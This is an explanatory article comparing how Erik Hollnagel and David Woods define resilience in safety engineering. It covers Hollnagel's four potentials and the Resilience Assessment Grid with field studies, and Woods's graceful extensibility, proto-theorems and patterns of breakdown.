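# How Erik Hollnagel and David Woods differ on resilience

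## What did Hollnagel and Woods agree on when they founded resilience engineering?

Resilience engineering is the branch of safety research that studies how systems of people and technology adapt to changing and surprising conditions. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods helped found it in the early 2000s, and have since come to define resilience differently. Hollnagel uses the word for a way of performing, in which an organisation functions as required on ordinary days as well as in a crisis. Woods calls a system brittle if its performance collapses suddenly when events push it to or past its limits, and he uses "resilience" for the opposite of brittleness.

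Hollnagel and Woods had worked together for two decades by the time resilience engineering had a name, and both still base their arguments on premises they agreed on in those years.

### From control rooms to resilience

Woods, a cognitive psychologist, joined the research centre of the reactor maker Westinghouse in 1979, the year of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In Profound's podcast interview *Dr David Woods Resilience and Complexity Part One*, he recalled that late that year a room full of engineers greeted him as "our new cognitive guy" and asked him to explain how people had gone wrong in the accident. He told them he had left the book explaining this in his office, although no such book existed.

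He and Hollnagel offered the beginnings of one in a 1983 paper that introduced the term cognitive systems engineering. They proposed to study a plant's operators, displays and automation as a single "joint cognitive system", and to ask how well the whole system notices a fault, works out what is happening and decides what to do. The operators at Three Mile Island had been confused about the state of their reactor. An investigator studying the joint system would ask why trained people could not tell from their instruments what the plant was doing, rather than stopping at human error. Hollnagel and Woods set the approach out at length in two books, both titled *Joint Cognitive Systems*, in 2005 and 2006.

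In October 2004, fourteen senior researchers met at Söderköping in Sweden for the first symposium on resilience engineering, sponsored by Sweden's civil aviation authority and its nuclear inspectorate. Hollnagel, Woods and the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson edited the resulting book, *Resilience Engineering: Concepts and Precepts*, which came out in 2006. In *Resilience Engineering*, a review for a Royal Aeronautical Society group, Evans (2006) counted 21 papers in the book, mostly by academics. Hollnagel and Woods were by then well-established professors. Hollnagel had recently moved to the École des Mines in Paris after some years at Linköping in Sweden, and Woods was at Ohio State University. They wrote the prologue and epilogue together. Each also wrote a chapter on what resilience is, and Woods already contrasted it with brittleness in his.

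### Failure and success come from the same work

In *Resilience Engineering Concepts*, the prologue to the 2006 book, Woods and Hollnagel complained that hindsight dominates safety work. After an accident, investigators look for the cause, and the organisation removes it so that the same thing cannot happen again. This practice depends on the assumption that failures have different kinds of causes from successes, which Hollnagel later named the "hypothesis of different causes". If both had the same causes, as Nemeth and Hollnagel (2022) point out in *Advancing Resilient Performance*, eliminating the causes of failure would also make success less likely.

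The 2006 volume rejects the hypothesis. It describes failures as "the flip side of successes" and traces both to performance variability, the ordinary adjustments people make to fit their work to the conditions. Suppose a nurse cuts short one patient's routine check to reach another who is getting worse. On most days this is good judgement and nobody remarks on it. If the first patient also deteriorates, an investigator will call the same decision a violation, even though the nurse reasoned in the same way.

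In *From protection to resilience*, Hollnagel (2008) argues that people have to adjust their work because their procedures are incomplete. Nobody can write complete instructions for a system without first describing it completely. That is possible only if people know how the system works, the description does not need too many details, they can finish it reasonably quickly, and the system stays the same while they write. Hollnagel calls such systems tractable, and thinks that most systems of interest to industrial safety no longer are, because they change faster than anyone can describe them. Their procedures therefore have gaps, which workers fill by interpreting the rules to suit each case. Because time and resources are finite, these adjustments are approximate. They are usually good enough, but occasionally several that were each good enough combine to cause an accident.

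Woods reaches the same conclusion from two facts he treats as inescapable: resources are finite and the environment keeps changing. In *Resilience is a Verb*, Woods (2018) concluded that plans, procedures and automation can therefore never cover everything that will happen. He calls the work of coping with the rest "SNAFU catching", after an acronym used by American soldiers in the Second World War (in its polite version, "situation normal, all fouled up"). Technology may help, but Woods considers SNAFU catching a fundamentally human capability.

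He also explains why managers often fail to see this work. Skilled people adapt so easily that the problem looks less difficult than it was, and from a distance the plan seems to have produced the smooth result. When a surprise does disrupt the work, managers conclude that somebody departed from the plan, and they press harder for compliance. Staff who fear being punished if an improvisation goes badly then stop improvising, which weakens the organisation's ability to make up for gaps in its plans.

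Hollnagel's 2008 paper has a close counterpart to this in what he calls Theory W and Theory Z. Under Theory W, systems are safe because designers foresaw every contingency, procedures are complete and operators behave as trained. Under Theory Z, systems are safe because people learn to work around design flaws, interpret procedures, and notice and correct things that go wrong. A manager who believes Theory W will try to suppress variability with barriers, rules and automation. One who believes Theory Z will watch how everyday adjustments combine, damping them when they could get out of control and encouraging them when they help.

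The evidence for these premises comes mostly from close observation of people at work. Woods cites studies of emergency departments adapting to changing patient loads, space shuttle mission control, and engineers who keep large web services running. These case studies are good evidence that people fill gaps in plans, because researchers can watch them do it. They are weaker evidence of how often the adjustments prevent or cause harm, since researchers chose many of the cases because people coped in interesting ways.

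### The contrast with listing hazards

The founders set all this against methods that list known hazards and estimate how probable each one is. A standard tool is the fault tree. An analyst starts from an unwanted event, such as the loss of cooling in a reactor, and works back to the combinations of component failures that would produce it. If cooling is lost only when two pumps both fail, and each pump fails once in a thousand demands, the analyst multiplies:

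1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. Hollnagel (2010), in *Resilience Engineering*, a set of lecture slides, listed further assumptions common in such work: that each element either works or fails, that events follow a fixed order, and that the influence of context is limited and quantifiable. Suppose one technician services both pumps on a short-staffed night and takes the same sensible-looking shortcut on each. The pumps may fail together, and the figure of one in a million is far too low. Analysts call this common-cause failure and correct for it. But they can correct only for the dependencies they have thought of, and the founders argued that in a changing system the ones nobody thought of matter a great deal.

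Leveson, one of the 2006 book's editors, disputes how fair this is to ordinary safety engineering. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) objects to "Safety-I", Hollnagel's later label for what he believes engineers now do to prevent accidents. She argues that the description has little or no resemblance to anything safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. Her objection challenges the description of the older methods, but not the claim that people must adjust their work because plans have gaps.

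The early texts were milder than the later slogans. Hollnagel and Rigaud (2006), in *Proceedings of the second resilience engineering symposium*, criticised conventional approaches for relying on hindsight, error tabulation and probabilistic risk management, but they wanted organisations to monitor and revise their risk models, which meant keeping them. Hollnagel wrote in 2008 that safety by design must be "complemented" by safety in day-to-day management. He also accepted that the established methods, most of which date from about 1965 to 1985, had suited the systems of their time.

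### What "resilience" meant before

The word "resilience" had a long history before the founders adopted it. In his undated essay *Resilience Engineering*, Hollnagel traces it to a property of timber, the ability of some kinds of wood to take a sudden and severe load without breaking. Psychologists and business writers adopted the word later. Woods (2015) called the concept "hyper-popular" and sorted its technical uses into four groups. His own work concerns two of them, and most readers will have the other two in mind.

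The first of these is rebound, the return to a previous state after a shock. The second is robustness, the ability to withstand disturbances that were foreseen and designed for, as a sea wall holds back water up to the height its builders chose. Both are easy to confuse with what resilience engineers study. Evans's sympathetic review of the 2006 book, for example, described its subject as "robustness to hazards". Woods distinguishes robustness from resilience because making a system more robust to expected disturbances can leave it more fragile to unexpected ones. He takes this trade-off from work by the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle.

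The ecologist C. S. Holling had drawn a related distinction much earlier. Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, observed that an engineer who builds a device for a narrow range of predictable conditions will care about constant performance, whereas in a system that keeps meeting the unexpected, what matters is whether it persists at all. Holling (1996), in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, turned this into two measures. "Engineering resilience" is resistance to disturbance near a steady state, together with the speed of return to it. "Ecological resilience" is the amount of disturbance a system can absorb before it changes its structure and begins to behave in a different way. (The name is unlucky. Holling's "engineering resilience" is a form of rebound, and resilience engineering is about something else.)

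One of his examples shows how a system can have one without the other. On the semi-arid grasslands of east and south Africa, wild herds grazed intensely and then moved on. This kept a balance between deep-rooted grasses that survive drought and more productive grasses that do not. Ranchers replaced the herds with cattle at a steady, moderate density. Under constant light grazing, the productive grasses crowded out the hardy ones, and for a while the land yielded more. Then a drought that the old mixture would have survived could turn the grassland into shrub, and such changes can be practically irreversible. The ranchers had smoothed out the variability that kept the system going. Hollnagel and Woods say much the same of managers who enforce compliance, although the workers in their case, such as nurses, adjust deliberately, unlike grass.

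Hollnagel and Woods wanted resilience to mean more than absorbing a disturbance. Holling's ecological measure stops at the point where a system changes its structure, but an organisation may survive precisely by changing how it works. Woods (2016), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, gives the example of an emergency department after a mass-casualty event, which has to bring in new resources, responses and priorities to keep treating patients. To do this, it needs adaptive capacity, a system's existing potential to change how it works when future events require it. The department must have this capacity before the ambulances arrive. For Woods, adaptive capacity also includes the ability to recognise that a plan still fits and to carry on with it. He points to shuttle mission control, whose staff prepared for anomalies while expecting the next one to differ from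 all those they had practised.

### Something a system does

In the epilogue to the 2006 book, Hollnagel and Woods wrote that safety is something a system does rather than something it has. They took the same view of resilience, and both still hold it. Woods titled his 2018 paper "Resilience is a verb" and credited Hollnagel with repeatedly making this point from the start. Nemeth and Hollnagel quote the title with approval, objecting only that "resilient is an adjective" would be better grammar.

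In *RAG*, a chapter on measuring resilience, Hollnagel drew a practical consequence from these shared premises, arguing that one cannot measure a process by counting outcomes such as accidents or incidents. If the same adjustments produce good and bad outcomes, a ward with no accidents this year and a ward with one may have worked in the same way. Suppose staff on a ward give medicines ten thousand times and cause serious harm once. Nobody can tell from that count of one how the other 9,999 went, or how many of them involved someone rescuing a failing plan.

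The count also reflects past conditions, which may have changed. In the Increment interview *Dr. David D. Woods*, Woods made this point about reliability, which he called "a record from the past" and considered a guide to the future only if the future resembles it. A low count can also hide a growing danger, because people who are good at catching problems keep it low while the demands on them rise, until they have no capacity left. Woods thinks adaptive systems in complex environments typically improve steadily on some indicators but suffer sudden collapses that puzzle everyone.

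Accident counts are still useful because they record real harm, and a run of accidents is a good reason to think that an organisation is coping badly. But having few accidents does not show that an organisation can handle the next surprise. Before that surprise comes, a system can have only the potential to adapt, and Hollnagel and Woods wrote in the epilogue that "we can only measure the potential for resilience but not resilience itself".

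## What does Hollnagel mean by resilience, and how does he measure it?

Hollnagel measures an organisation's potential for resilience by asking its staff how well it responds, monitors, learns and anticipates. He prefers this to counting accidents because of his view of everyday work.

### Everyday adjustments

Nurses on an acute medical unit in a London hospital described trying to lighten the next shift's workload, in focus groups for *Using the Resilience Assessment Grid to Analyse and Improve Organisational Resilience* (Alders, Rafferty and Anderson, 2022). How much a nurse can do depends on how many patients have arrived and how ill they are, so the nurses have to judge it each time. These judgements are an everyday example of performance variability.

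Suppose a nurse fills in a patient's discharge papers early, expecting the last blood test to be normal, as it nearly always is. The busy nurse who takes over assumes the first nurse has seen the result. Both shortcuts save time and work on most days. One day the result is late and abnormal, and the patient goes home before anyone has read it.

Hollnagel calls the choice each nurse made an efficiency–thoroughness trade-off. When several such choices reinforce one another, he calls this functional resonance, and he devised a method for mapping how variations in one activity affect others. He supports the founders' view that success and failure come from the same work by quoting the physicist Ernst Mach, who wrote that knowledge and error flow from the same mental sources and that only success can tell them apart.

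A manager who knew only the ward's written procedure would not know that nurses take these shortcuts every week. Safety researchers use "work as imagined" to mean the job as managers and procedure writers picture it, and "work as done" to mean what people actually do. In *The resilience potentials*, a chapter of his book *Safety-II in Practice*, Hollnagel argues that managers can make good outcomes more likely only if they have a reasonably good understanding of work as done.

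Hollnagel does not conclude that workers may ignore rules. Nemeth and Hollnagel describe a scheme by Akinori Komatsubara that separates technical regulations, rules and guides. Under this scheme, workers must follow technical regulations strictly, but they may depart from rules in an emergency and adapt guides within accepted norms. Managers, who know both their staff and the conditions, help workers decide when to deviate.

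If everyday adjustments produce most of an organisation's good results, the organisation should study and support those adjustments to stay safe. Hollnagel calls this view Safety-II. It treats safety as the ability to make things go right, whereas Safety-I treats it as the absence of failures. In *How Resilient Is Your Organisation?*, Hollnagel (2010) argued that more success must mean less failure, because nothing can go right and wrong at the same time.

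That follows only if the amount of work stays the same. A ward that gives 10,000 doses of medicine and gets 9,900 right makes 100 mistakes. If it grows to 20,000 doses and gets 19,840 right, its success rate rises from 99 to 99.2 per cent, but it makes 160 mistakes. The argument also depends on a single standard of success, since a task can finish on time and still injure someone.

### How the definition widened

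In the 2006 book, Hollnagel defined resilience as an organisation's intrinsic ability to "maintain or regain a dynamically stable state", and so keep operating after a major mishap or under continuous stress. He now regards this definition as a product of its time. It contrasts a system that works with one that has broken down, and covers only threats, risks and stress.

By 2010 Hollnagel had changed his definition, and a system was now resilient if it could adjust how it works before, during or after "changes and disturbances" and so "sustain required operations", whether or not anyone expected the conditions. The new definition covered ordinary days, and also preparation, since an organisation can adjust before anything happens. It no longer mentioned a stable state. A hospital that turns its operating theatres into intensive care wards during an epidemic has left its usual state, but under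 the 2010 definition it is resilient if it goes on treating the patients it has to treat.

The third version replaced "changes and disturbances" with "events", which Hollnagel uses to cover opportunities as well. If a haulage firm's main rival closes and the rival's customers all ring on the same morning, the firm has to adjust quickly even though nothing has gone wrong. Hollnagel argues that a system that cannot use opportunities is not much better off in the long run than one that cannot deal with threats. He wanted this change to separate resilience from safety altogether, and he also objects to defining resilience by contrast with brittleness.

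Hollnagel has kept revising his definition of resilience. His newest working definition, written with Nemeth, is the ability to succeed under varying conditions, so that as many outcomes as possible are intended and acceptable. He used nearly the same words to define safety in 2010, although he wants to separate the two. This broader definition also makes resilient performance hard to distinguish from running an organisation well, and much depends on who decides which operations are "required" and which outcomes are "acceptable".

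### The four potentials

To perform in this way, Hollnagel argues, an organisation needs the potential to respond, to monitor, to learn and to anticipate.

Responding means knowing what to do and when, and having the resources to do it in time. An organisation may carry out a prepared action, change what it is already doing or invent something new. *Government Actions and Their Relation to Resilience in Healthcare*, a study of New South Wales and Ontario during the COVID-19 pandemic, gives an example of each: activating a pandemic plan, reorganising services to free capacity, and introducing new requirements for indoor ventilation.

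Monitoring means watching for anything inside or outside the organisation that could soon affect its work. In a pandemic, this includes the number of cases and free intensive care beds. Hollnagel wants organisations to rely on leading indicators, which change before the event they predict. He cautions that people who do not understand how their organisation works often choose indicators based on a spurious correlation.

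Hollnagel argues that learning has taken place only if behaviour changes. Learning requires frequent opportunities, events that resemble one another and some way to confirm that people have learned the right thing. People therefore learn little from rare accidents, and recording them in a database is no substitute for studying the far more frequent occasions when work goes well.

Anticipating means considering developments beyond current operations, such as new laws, technologies or customer needs. Acting on a forecast wastes effort if the forecast is wrong, but waiting until the need is certain may require a larger and more expensive response.

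Hollnagel uses four kinds of system to show how the potentials build on each other. Take an emergency department in winter:

- A system of the first kind monitors and responds. The department sees its waiting room fill up and calls in extra staff. It may survive for a time this way, but Hollnagel does not consider it really resilient.
- A system of the second kind also learns. After a bad January, the department changes which signs it watches and calls for help sooner.
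- A system of the third kind also anticipates. In autumn the department studies the influenza forecasts and hires staff before anyone falls ill.
- A system of the fourth kind anticipates the effects of its own changes too. The department asks whether family doctors will send it more patients once they hear that it has more staff, and plans for that.

A weakness in one potential therefore weakens the others. Afonso-Fernandes, Barbosa and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing resilience potentials in management of occupational safety and health in hospitals*, point out that poor monitoring makes every event a surprise, so responses are worse, and that an organisation that does not learn will keep preparing for the same events.

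Hollnagel thinks every organisation needs to respond, monitor, learn and anticipate, but he does not prescribe a balance among them. Responding matters more than anticipating for a fire brigade, while the two may matter equally for a sales organisation. In his experience, all organisations put effort into responding, and many put effort into learning, though often in a stereotyped way. Fewer keep monitoring through long quiet periods, and very few take anticipation seriously.

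### From questions to a radar chart

The Resilience Assessment Grid (RAG), which Hollnagel first called the Resilience Analysis Grid, is a method for rating the four potentials. Its general version has 64 questions on 39 topics, such as which events the organisation has a prepared response for, how quickly it can respond and how far ahead it looks.

The first step is to rewrite these questions for the organisation, because Hollnagel did not intend anyone to use them as written. This can take a lot of work. In *Measurement of resilience potential*, Chuang, Ou and colleagues (2020) report that their team, which included Hollnagel, went through five versions to adapt the RAG for emergency departments in Taiwan. They dropped a question about how far ahead the department looks in its daily work, because one reviewer objected that an emergency department "always looks ahead". They also cut the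 monitoring questions from 20 to 7. The final version had 38 questions and still took about two hours to answer.

Next, people who know the work well answer the questions, and they or the analysts rate the answers on an ordered, Likert-type scale. Hollnagel's grades run from "excellent" down to "deficient", and he asks raters to judge how the organisation typically works rather than how badly its last accident went. The Taiwanese team could not agree on what "excellent" would mean for an emergency department, so they used four numbered levels instead, with 4 for the best practice among the answers they had collected.

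The analyst then draws a radar chart for each potential. Each topic has its own axis running out from the centre, and a line joins the ratings, so a weak topic appears as a dent. Another chart, with one axis for each potential, shows all four together.

A chart shows the organisation at one point in time, so the last step is to repeat the exercise after the organisation has tried to improve, preferably with the same people, and see whether the shape has changed. *The application of resilience assessment grid in healthcare* (Safi, Thude and colleagues, 2022) reviewed twelve studies and found only one that had repeated the RAG. In that study, staff at a Canadian emergency department had discussed the potentials at monthly meetings, chosen measures of their performance and drawn up an action plan.

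### Why Hollnagel opposes rankings and averages

Hollnagel designed the RAG to help an organisation manage itself over time. It is poorly suited to comparing organisations, because each answers different questions and its raters have their own idea of what is good. Researchers have made such comparisons anyway. One survey in Safi and colleagues' review covered 172 anaesthesiologists in 16 countries. Chuang and colleagues call comparison between hospitals "not ideal" but do not rule it out.

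Averaging the scores within one organisation causes a different problem, because the mean can hide a serious weakness. Suppose raters give an organisation 5 out of 5 for responding, monitoring and anticipating, and 1 for learning. Its mean is 4, the same as that of an organisation with 4 on everything. But the first organisation barely learns, so its excellent responses will suit its circumstances less and less. Hollnagel holds that an organisation that lacks any one potential is not resilient, however strong the other three are.

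Chuang and colleagues' field test shows how arbitrary a single figure can be. They interviewed four senior staff of one emergency department and arrived at 61.6 per cent for responding, 33.9 for monitoring, 86.1 for learning and 56.3 for anticipating. To combine these, they plotted them on four axes at right angles and calculated the area of the resulting shape as a share of the largest possible area. That is the same as adding each pair of opposite scores, multiplying the two sums and dividing by four:

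(0.616 + 0.861) × (0.339 + 0.563) ÷ 4 = 0.333

The overall score of 33 per cent is lower than any of the four scores it combines, which average 59 per cent. If the team had swapped learning and anticipating on the chart, the same answers would have produced 35 per cent. They knew the order mattered and told users to keep it fixed. They also warned that executives may like an overall score because it makes the world look simple, and called it "a dangerous illusion".

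The detailed ratings were more useful. The department received top marks for knowing when to start and stop a response, but the lowest mark for verification. On the team's scale, that meant it never checked or changed the resources it had planned for emergencies.

### What happened when others used it

In *Measuring Resilience Potentials* (2020), two researchers at Central Queensland University described a pilot in an Australian road transport company with over 600 staff. They gave 29 questions to 26 middle managers and supervisors, 15 of whom replied. The possible answers were "yes", "no" and "unknown", rather than points on a Likert-type scale. The managers answered "yes" to 83 per cent of the questions on learning and 77 per cent of those on responding, but to only 41 per cent of those on monitoring. They answered "unknown" to 58 per cent of the monitoring questions and "no" to hardly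 any. The researchers could not tell whether the managers had misunderstood these questions or did not know what their company monitored, but in either case the low figure does not show that the company monitored badly.

*Quantifying resilience potentials in construction* (Tierra-Arévalo, Pardo-Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 questions about how far the safety plan for a building site in Málaga supported each potential. Answers were on a scale from 0 ("never") to 5 ("always"). The plan scored 4.15 for keeping up with changes in the work but 1.92 for letting workers adjust their own actions, which Hollnagel wants organisations to support. All 13 respondents were managers or safety specialists, so the scores don't show how much workers adjusted their actions beyond what the plan allowed.

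The largest of these studies is by Afonso-Fernandes and colleagues, who surveyed 404 staff at three Portuguese hospitals about the management of occupational safety.

| Study | Respondents | Scale | Respond | Monitor | Learn | Anticipate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues | 4 | Area score, % | 61.6 | 33.9 | 86.1 | 56.3 |
| *Measuring Resilience Potentials* | 15 | "Yes" answers, % | 77.0 | 41.3 | 83.3 | 52.9 |
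| Tierra-Arévalo and colleagues | 13 | Mean, 0–5 | 3.09 | 1.99 | 2.12 | 1.80 |
| Afonso-Fernandes and colleagues | 404 | Hospital means, 1–5 | 2.9–3.3 | 2.7–2.9 | 2.9–3.5 | 2.7–3.2 |

The scales differ between rows, so only the ranking within each row is meaningful. Monitoring ranks last or close to last in every row, which fits Hollnagel's remark that few organisations sustain it. It may also rank low because staff find it the hardest potential to judge.

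*The Resilience Analysis Grid in Healthcare* (Dirkx, 2025), a master's thesis from Hasselt University in Belgium, offers some evidence for this. Dirkx asked health workers whether they could answer each of Hollnagel's original questions and whether it seemed relevant. Eighteen people took part and eleven finished. Most of their answers were favourable, but for five of the ten monitoring questions, fewer than half of the respondents agreed that they could answer. They more often thought these questions relevant. Seven others told Dirkx that they had not completed the survey because the questions were too difficult to understand. The favourable answers therefore probably come from people who were already comfortable with the theory. The sample is tiny, but the result supports Hollnagel's insistence on rewriting the questions.

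### Do the ratings predict anything?

The main objection to the RAG is that people may rate their organisation highly and then see it fail under stress. In a Delft master's thesis, *Resilience Engineering in Healthcare*, Kuvrag (2025) argues that because staff assess themselves, the results largely reflect their beliefs about the organisation rather than its observed behaviour. A department might rate its readiness as excellent without noticing that it depends on one experienced nurse who happens to work most weekends.

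Hollnagel concedes part of this in *RAG*, where he accepts that an organisation cannot be assumed to realise its potentials when the need arises. He argues for measuring them because managers cannot control resilient performance directly, but can influence it through the potentials. On that view, a RAG is useful if it helps people find and repair weaknesses, even if it has no predictive value.

There is little evidence for this more modest claim either. All twelve studies that Safi and colleagues reviewed identified areas for improvement, but only two reported carrying the improvements out, and the researchers had not measured the benefits systematically. Safi and colleagues also object to averaging the answers for each potential without statistical evidence that the questions belong together.

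The Portuguese study supplies some of that evidence. Afonso-Fernandes and colleagues used factor analysis, which shows whether people who rate one item highly tend to rate certain others highly too. The items fell into four groups that matched Hollnagel's potentials. But the team had first removed 18 of their 47 items for fitting poorly, and they confirmed the pattern on the same 404 people, so a good fit was likely. Even a perfect fit would show only that staff answer consistently, not that a hospital with high ratings copes better with a surge of patients.

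A direct test would compare ratings with what happened afterwards. Hollnagel does not want the RAG used to compare organisations, so the fairest test would follow one emergency department through several winters to see whether it coped better as its ratings rose. None of the field studies above did this.

Kuvrag instead uses figures that hospitals already collect, such as waiting times and length of stay, and examines how they changed when emergency departments altered their work during the pandemic. Kuvrag had planned to use Dutch data but could not get suitable records, so turned to published studies of three such changes. Bedside COVID-19 testing and a rapid assessment area both improved the figures. An extra isolation step for patients with fever shortened some parts of their stay but lengthened their wait on arrival, with almost no net change. These figures measure results under real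 pressure, which RAG ratings do not, but Kuvrag had no ratings from the same departments to compare them with.

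## What does Woods mean by graceful extensibility, and can it be measured?

The waiting times that Kuvrag studied show how emergency departments coped with a pandemic, and Woods's account of resilience is about this kind of pressure. He uses "graceful extensibility" to mean a system's ability to extend its capacity to adapt when surprise challenges its limits. Two departments may have equally short waits on ordinary days. When twice the usual number of patients arrive, one calls in staff, treats people in the corridor and slows down a little, while the other comes to a standstill. The first keeps going because it has graceful extensibility, and Woods would call the second brittle.

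### An idea older than its name

In *Essential Characteristics of Resilience*, his chapter of the 2006 book, Woods pointed out that all systems adapt, if sometimes slowly, so resilience cannot simply mean adaptability. He reserved the word for how well a system handles disruptions outside the range it is built to adapt to. A thermostat adapts to a cold night by turning up the heating, but it can do nothing if the boiler breaks. The household can then borrow heaters from a neighbour, which is the kind of response Woods had in mind.

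In 2008 Woods and the safety consultant John Wreathall drew the idea as a graph. They borrowed the stress–strain plot, on which materials engineers record how far a metal bar stretches as they pull it harder. On their version, the vertical axis is the demand on an organisation and the horizontal axis is how far the organisation stretches to meet it. Allspaw, in *Fundamental*, a blog post for software engineers, quotes their description of its regions:

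- In the uniform region, the organisation's plans, procedures, training and staff stretch evenly as demand rises.
- In the extra region, gaps appear between what the plans can deliver and what the work requires. People fill them with extra effort, extra resources and new strategies.
- At the failure point, people have exhausted their ways of filling gaps. A steep drop towards this point is one kind of brittleness.

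An organisation can avoid the failure point by restructuring, which gives it a new uniform region at a higher level of demand. Allspaw gives the example of a website with one main database, which accepts changes, and several copies, which answer readers' requests. Engineers add copies as the number of readers grows. Eventually changes arrive so fast that the copies are always out of date, however many there are, and the engineers have to divide the data among several databases. Before then, staff may spend months making up for the old design's weaknesses without their managers noticing, until they burn out.

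Restructuring seldom brings lasting relief, because leaders respond to new capacity by demanding more work at a faster pace, and the organisation returns to its extra region. Woods and Hollnagel call this the law of stretched systems.

The graph explains the idea well, but it is hard to turn into a measurement. An engineer finds the breaking point of a steel bar by pulling similar bars until they snap. Nobody has a supply of similar hospitals, and a hospital that survives one overload may handle the next one differently. (Woods later tried to connect the graph to Hollnagel's four potentials.)

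In *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience*, Woods (2015) gave graceful extensibility its present name and distinguished it from rebound and robustness. *Graceful extensibility in asset management* (Moerman, Schraagen and colleagues, 2021) explains that the name is partly a play on software extensibility. Extensible software is designed so that others can add functions later without rebuilding it.

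Woods also distinguished graceful extensibility from sustained adaptability, the ability to keep adapting over long periods and through repeated change. A shop that improvises its way through a flood has extended itself once, but it may still close ten years later because it never adjusted to online competition. In 2018 Woods published a theory, centred on graceful extensibility, to explain why some systems keep adapting while others adapt at first but collapse when something else in their environment changes. *Plus c’est la même chose, plus ça change* (2021), a blog post on the theory, describes the same contrast.

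### Ten statements from two assumptions

In this theory, Woods assumes only that resources are finite and change continues, which he treats as inescapable facts. From these he derives ten statements he calls proto-theorems. He argues for them in words and does not prove them mathematically.

Woods uses the term "unit of adaptive behaviour" for any person, team, organisation or other part of a network that can adjust what it does. A unit has a range of possible responses, and its capacity for maneuver is the part of that range still available for coming demands. The unit reaches saturation when current demands have used up all of that capacity.

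Three statements concern managing the risk of saturation:

- **S1.** Every unit can adapt only so far.
- **S2.** Events will keep occurring outside that range, and a unit that cannot respond to them is liable to collapse.
- **S3.** Every unit therefore risks saturation, and needs some way to extend its range when demands threaten to exhaust it.

S1 follows from finite resources. S2 is meant to follow from continuing change, but it also needs the premise that change will sooner or later exceed any fixed range. In a mild climate, the temperature could change every day for decades without exceeding the range the thermostat can handle.

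Woods's notion of surprise makes that premise more plausible. He treats a unit's range of responses as a model of what it expects to face, and counts any event that doesn't fit the model as a surprise, however often such events occur. A team that plans its rota for no more than two people being ill at once may be surprised in this sense every winter.

Three more statements concern networks:

- **S4.** No unit has enough range to manage the risk of saturation alone, so units have to coordinate.
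- **S5.** Neighbouring units can monitor one another, and can enlarge or shrink one another's capacity for maneuver.
- **S6.** As other units pursue their own goals, they change the pressures on a unit, which then looks for a better balance among its own goals.

Keeping a larger reserve does not solve the problem, because any reserve is finite, and once an event exhausts it, a unit can get more capacity only from other units. But a ward that lends a nurse to the ward next door has one nurse fewer for its own patients. Woods therefore thinks that networks depend on reciprocity, in which a unit gives up some of its limited resources now and trusts the others to help it later. Managers who judge each unit only on its own targets give it a reason not to help the others.

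The remaining statements concern what Woods calls outmaneuvering constraints:

- **S7.** Units perform differently near saturation than far from it, so they need two forms of adaptive capacity, base and extended, and each limits the other.
- **S8.** Every unit acts from its own place in the network, and no place is best or gives a complete view.
- **S9.** Any view of a situation reveals some things and hides others, but units can overcome this by comparing several views.
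- **S10.** A unit's picture of its own capacity and that of others is never quite right, and it has to keep correcting it.

Base adaptive capacity handles ordinary variation, and an organisation improves it by getting the same results from fewer resources. Extended adaptive capacity comes into use near saturation, when the organisation has to get more than usual from the resources it has. An airline that flies every aircraft all day carries its passengers more cheaply than one that keeps two in reserve, but it has no spare aircraft when a storm leaves crews and planes in the wrong cities. The savings appear in the accounts every month, while the reserve may sit idle for years. Woods warns that organisations under pressure to produce can cut such resources without realising what they were for.

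Woods applies these ideas beyond organisations. In slides from a talk, Woods (2019) lists cells, bones, healthy and sick hearts, and whole societies among the systems that follow the same rules. The abstract of an IEEE Control Systems Society plenary lecture summarises the argument as "viability requires extensibility".

### Three patterns of breakdown

Before Woods proposed the theory, he and Branlat described three basic patterns in how adaptive systems fail, with examples from urban firefighting and crisis management. Woods later included all three in the theory's ten statements.

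Decompensation occurs when problems grow and spread faster than a system can respond, until it has no responses left. As ice builds up on one wing, for example, an autopilot may keep the plane level by correcting a little more each minute. The flight seems normal to the crew because these corrections hide the growing problem, so they miss the chance to act early. When the autopilot reaches the limit of its corrections and switches off, the plane suddenly rolls. Woods considers anticipation the main defence against decompensation.

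Units work at cross-purposes when each does what is sensible for itself but together they make things worse. Woods cites a study he co-authored of patients "boarding" in an emergency department, waiting for a bed elsewhere in the hospital. A ward that delays taking a new patient protects its own capacity for maneuver, but the patient stays in the emergency department, which then has less room for the next ambulance. To prevent this, units need skill at synchronising their work.

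Systems also get stuck in outdated approaches. Woods's example is the space shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003 after insulating foam had damaged its wing at launch. Shuttles had lost foam on earlier flights and landed safely, so managers had come to treat foam loss as a maintenance matter. Under pressure to keep to schedule, they discounted evidence that the shuttle was operating well outside its limits. Woods's remedy is proactive learning, which means revising such beliefs before an accident forces the organisation to.

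### Measuring what is left

Woods proposes to measure the risk of saturation by comparing a unit's remaining capacity for maneuver with the capacity it needs to meet present and future demands. He defines brittleness as too little graceful extensibility to manage that risk.

Suppose an intensive care unit has twelve beds, ten of them occupied, and one patient is well enough to move to an ordinary ward. The unit can take three more patients. If two operations planned for today will each send it a patient, it has one place to spare. If a road accident then brings in two more patients, it needs four places and has three. Its occupancy was 83 per cent all morning, but that figure doesn't account for the planned operations. And if the ordinary ward fills up, the unit can take only two more patients, even though nothing has changed inside it.

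Control engineers can calculate something similar quite precisely. An aircraft's rudder turns only so far, so they know at every moment how much movement is left. Woods cites work on a flight-control algorithm designed to take this remaining movement into account.

Hospital beds are easy to count, but it is harder to measure how many more the staff could open. They may be able to open two in a recovery room if the right nurses are on duty and agree to stay late, though nobody can be sure of that until they ask. Demand is even harder to estimate, because the events that matter most to Woods are those that the unit's plans did not include.

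Woods's own theory gives further reasons for doubt. He holds that a unit's limits are uncertain and keep changing, and that people discover them only by reaching them. He also expects units to underestimate demands and overestimate their base capacity. If he is right, staff who are asked how much capacity they have left will usually overestimate it.

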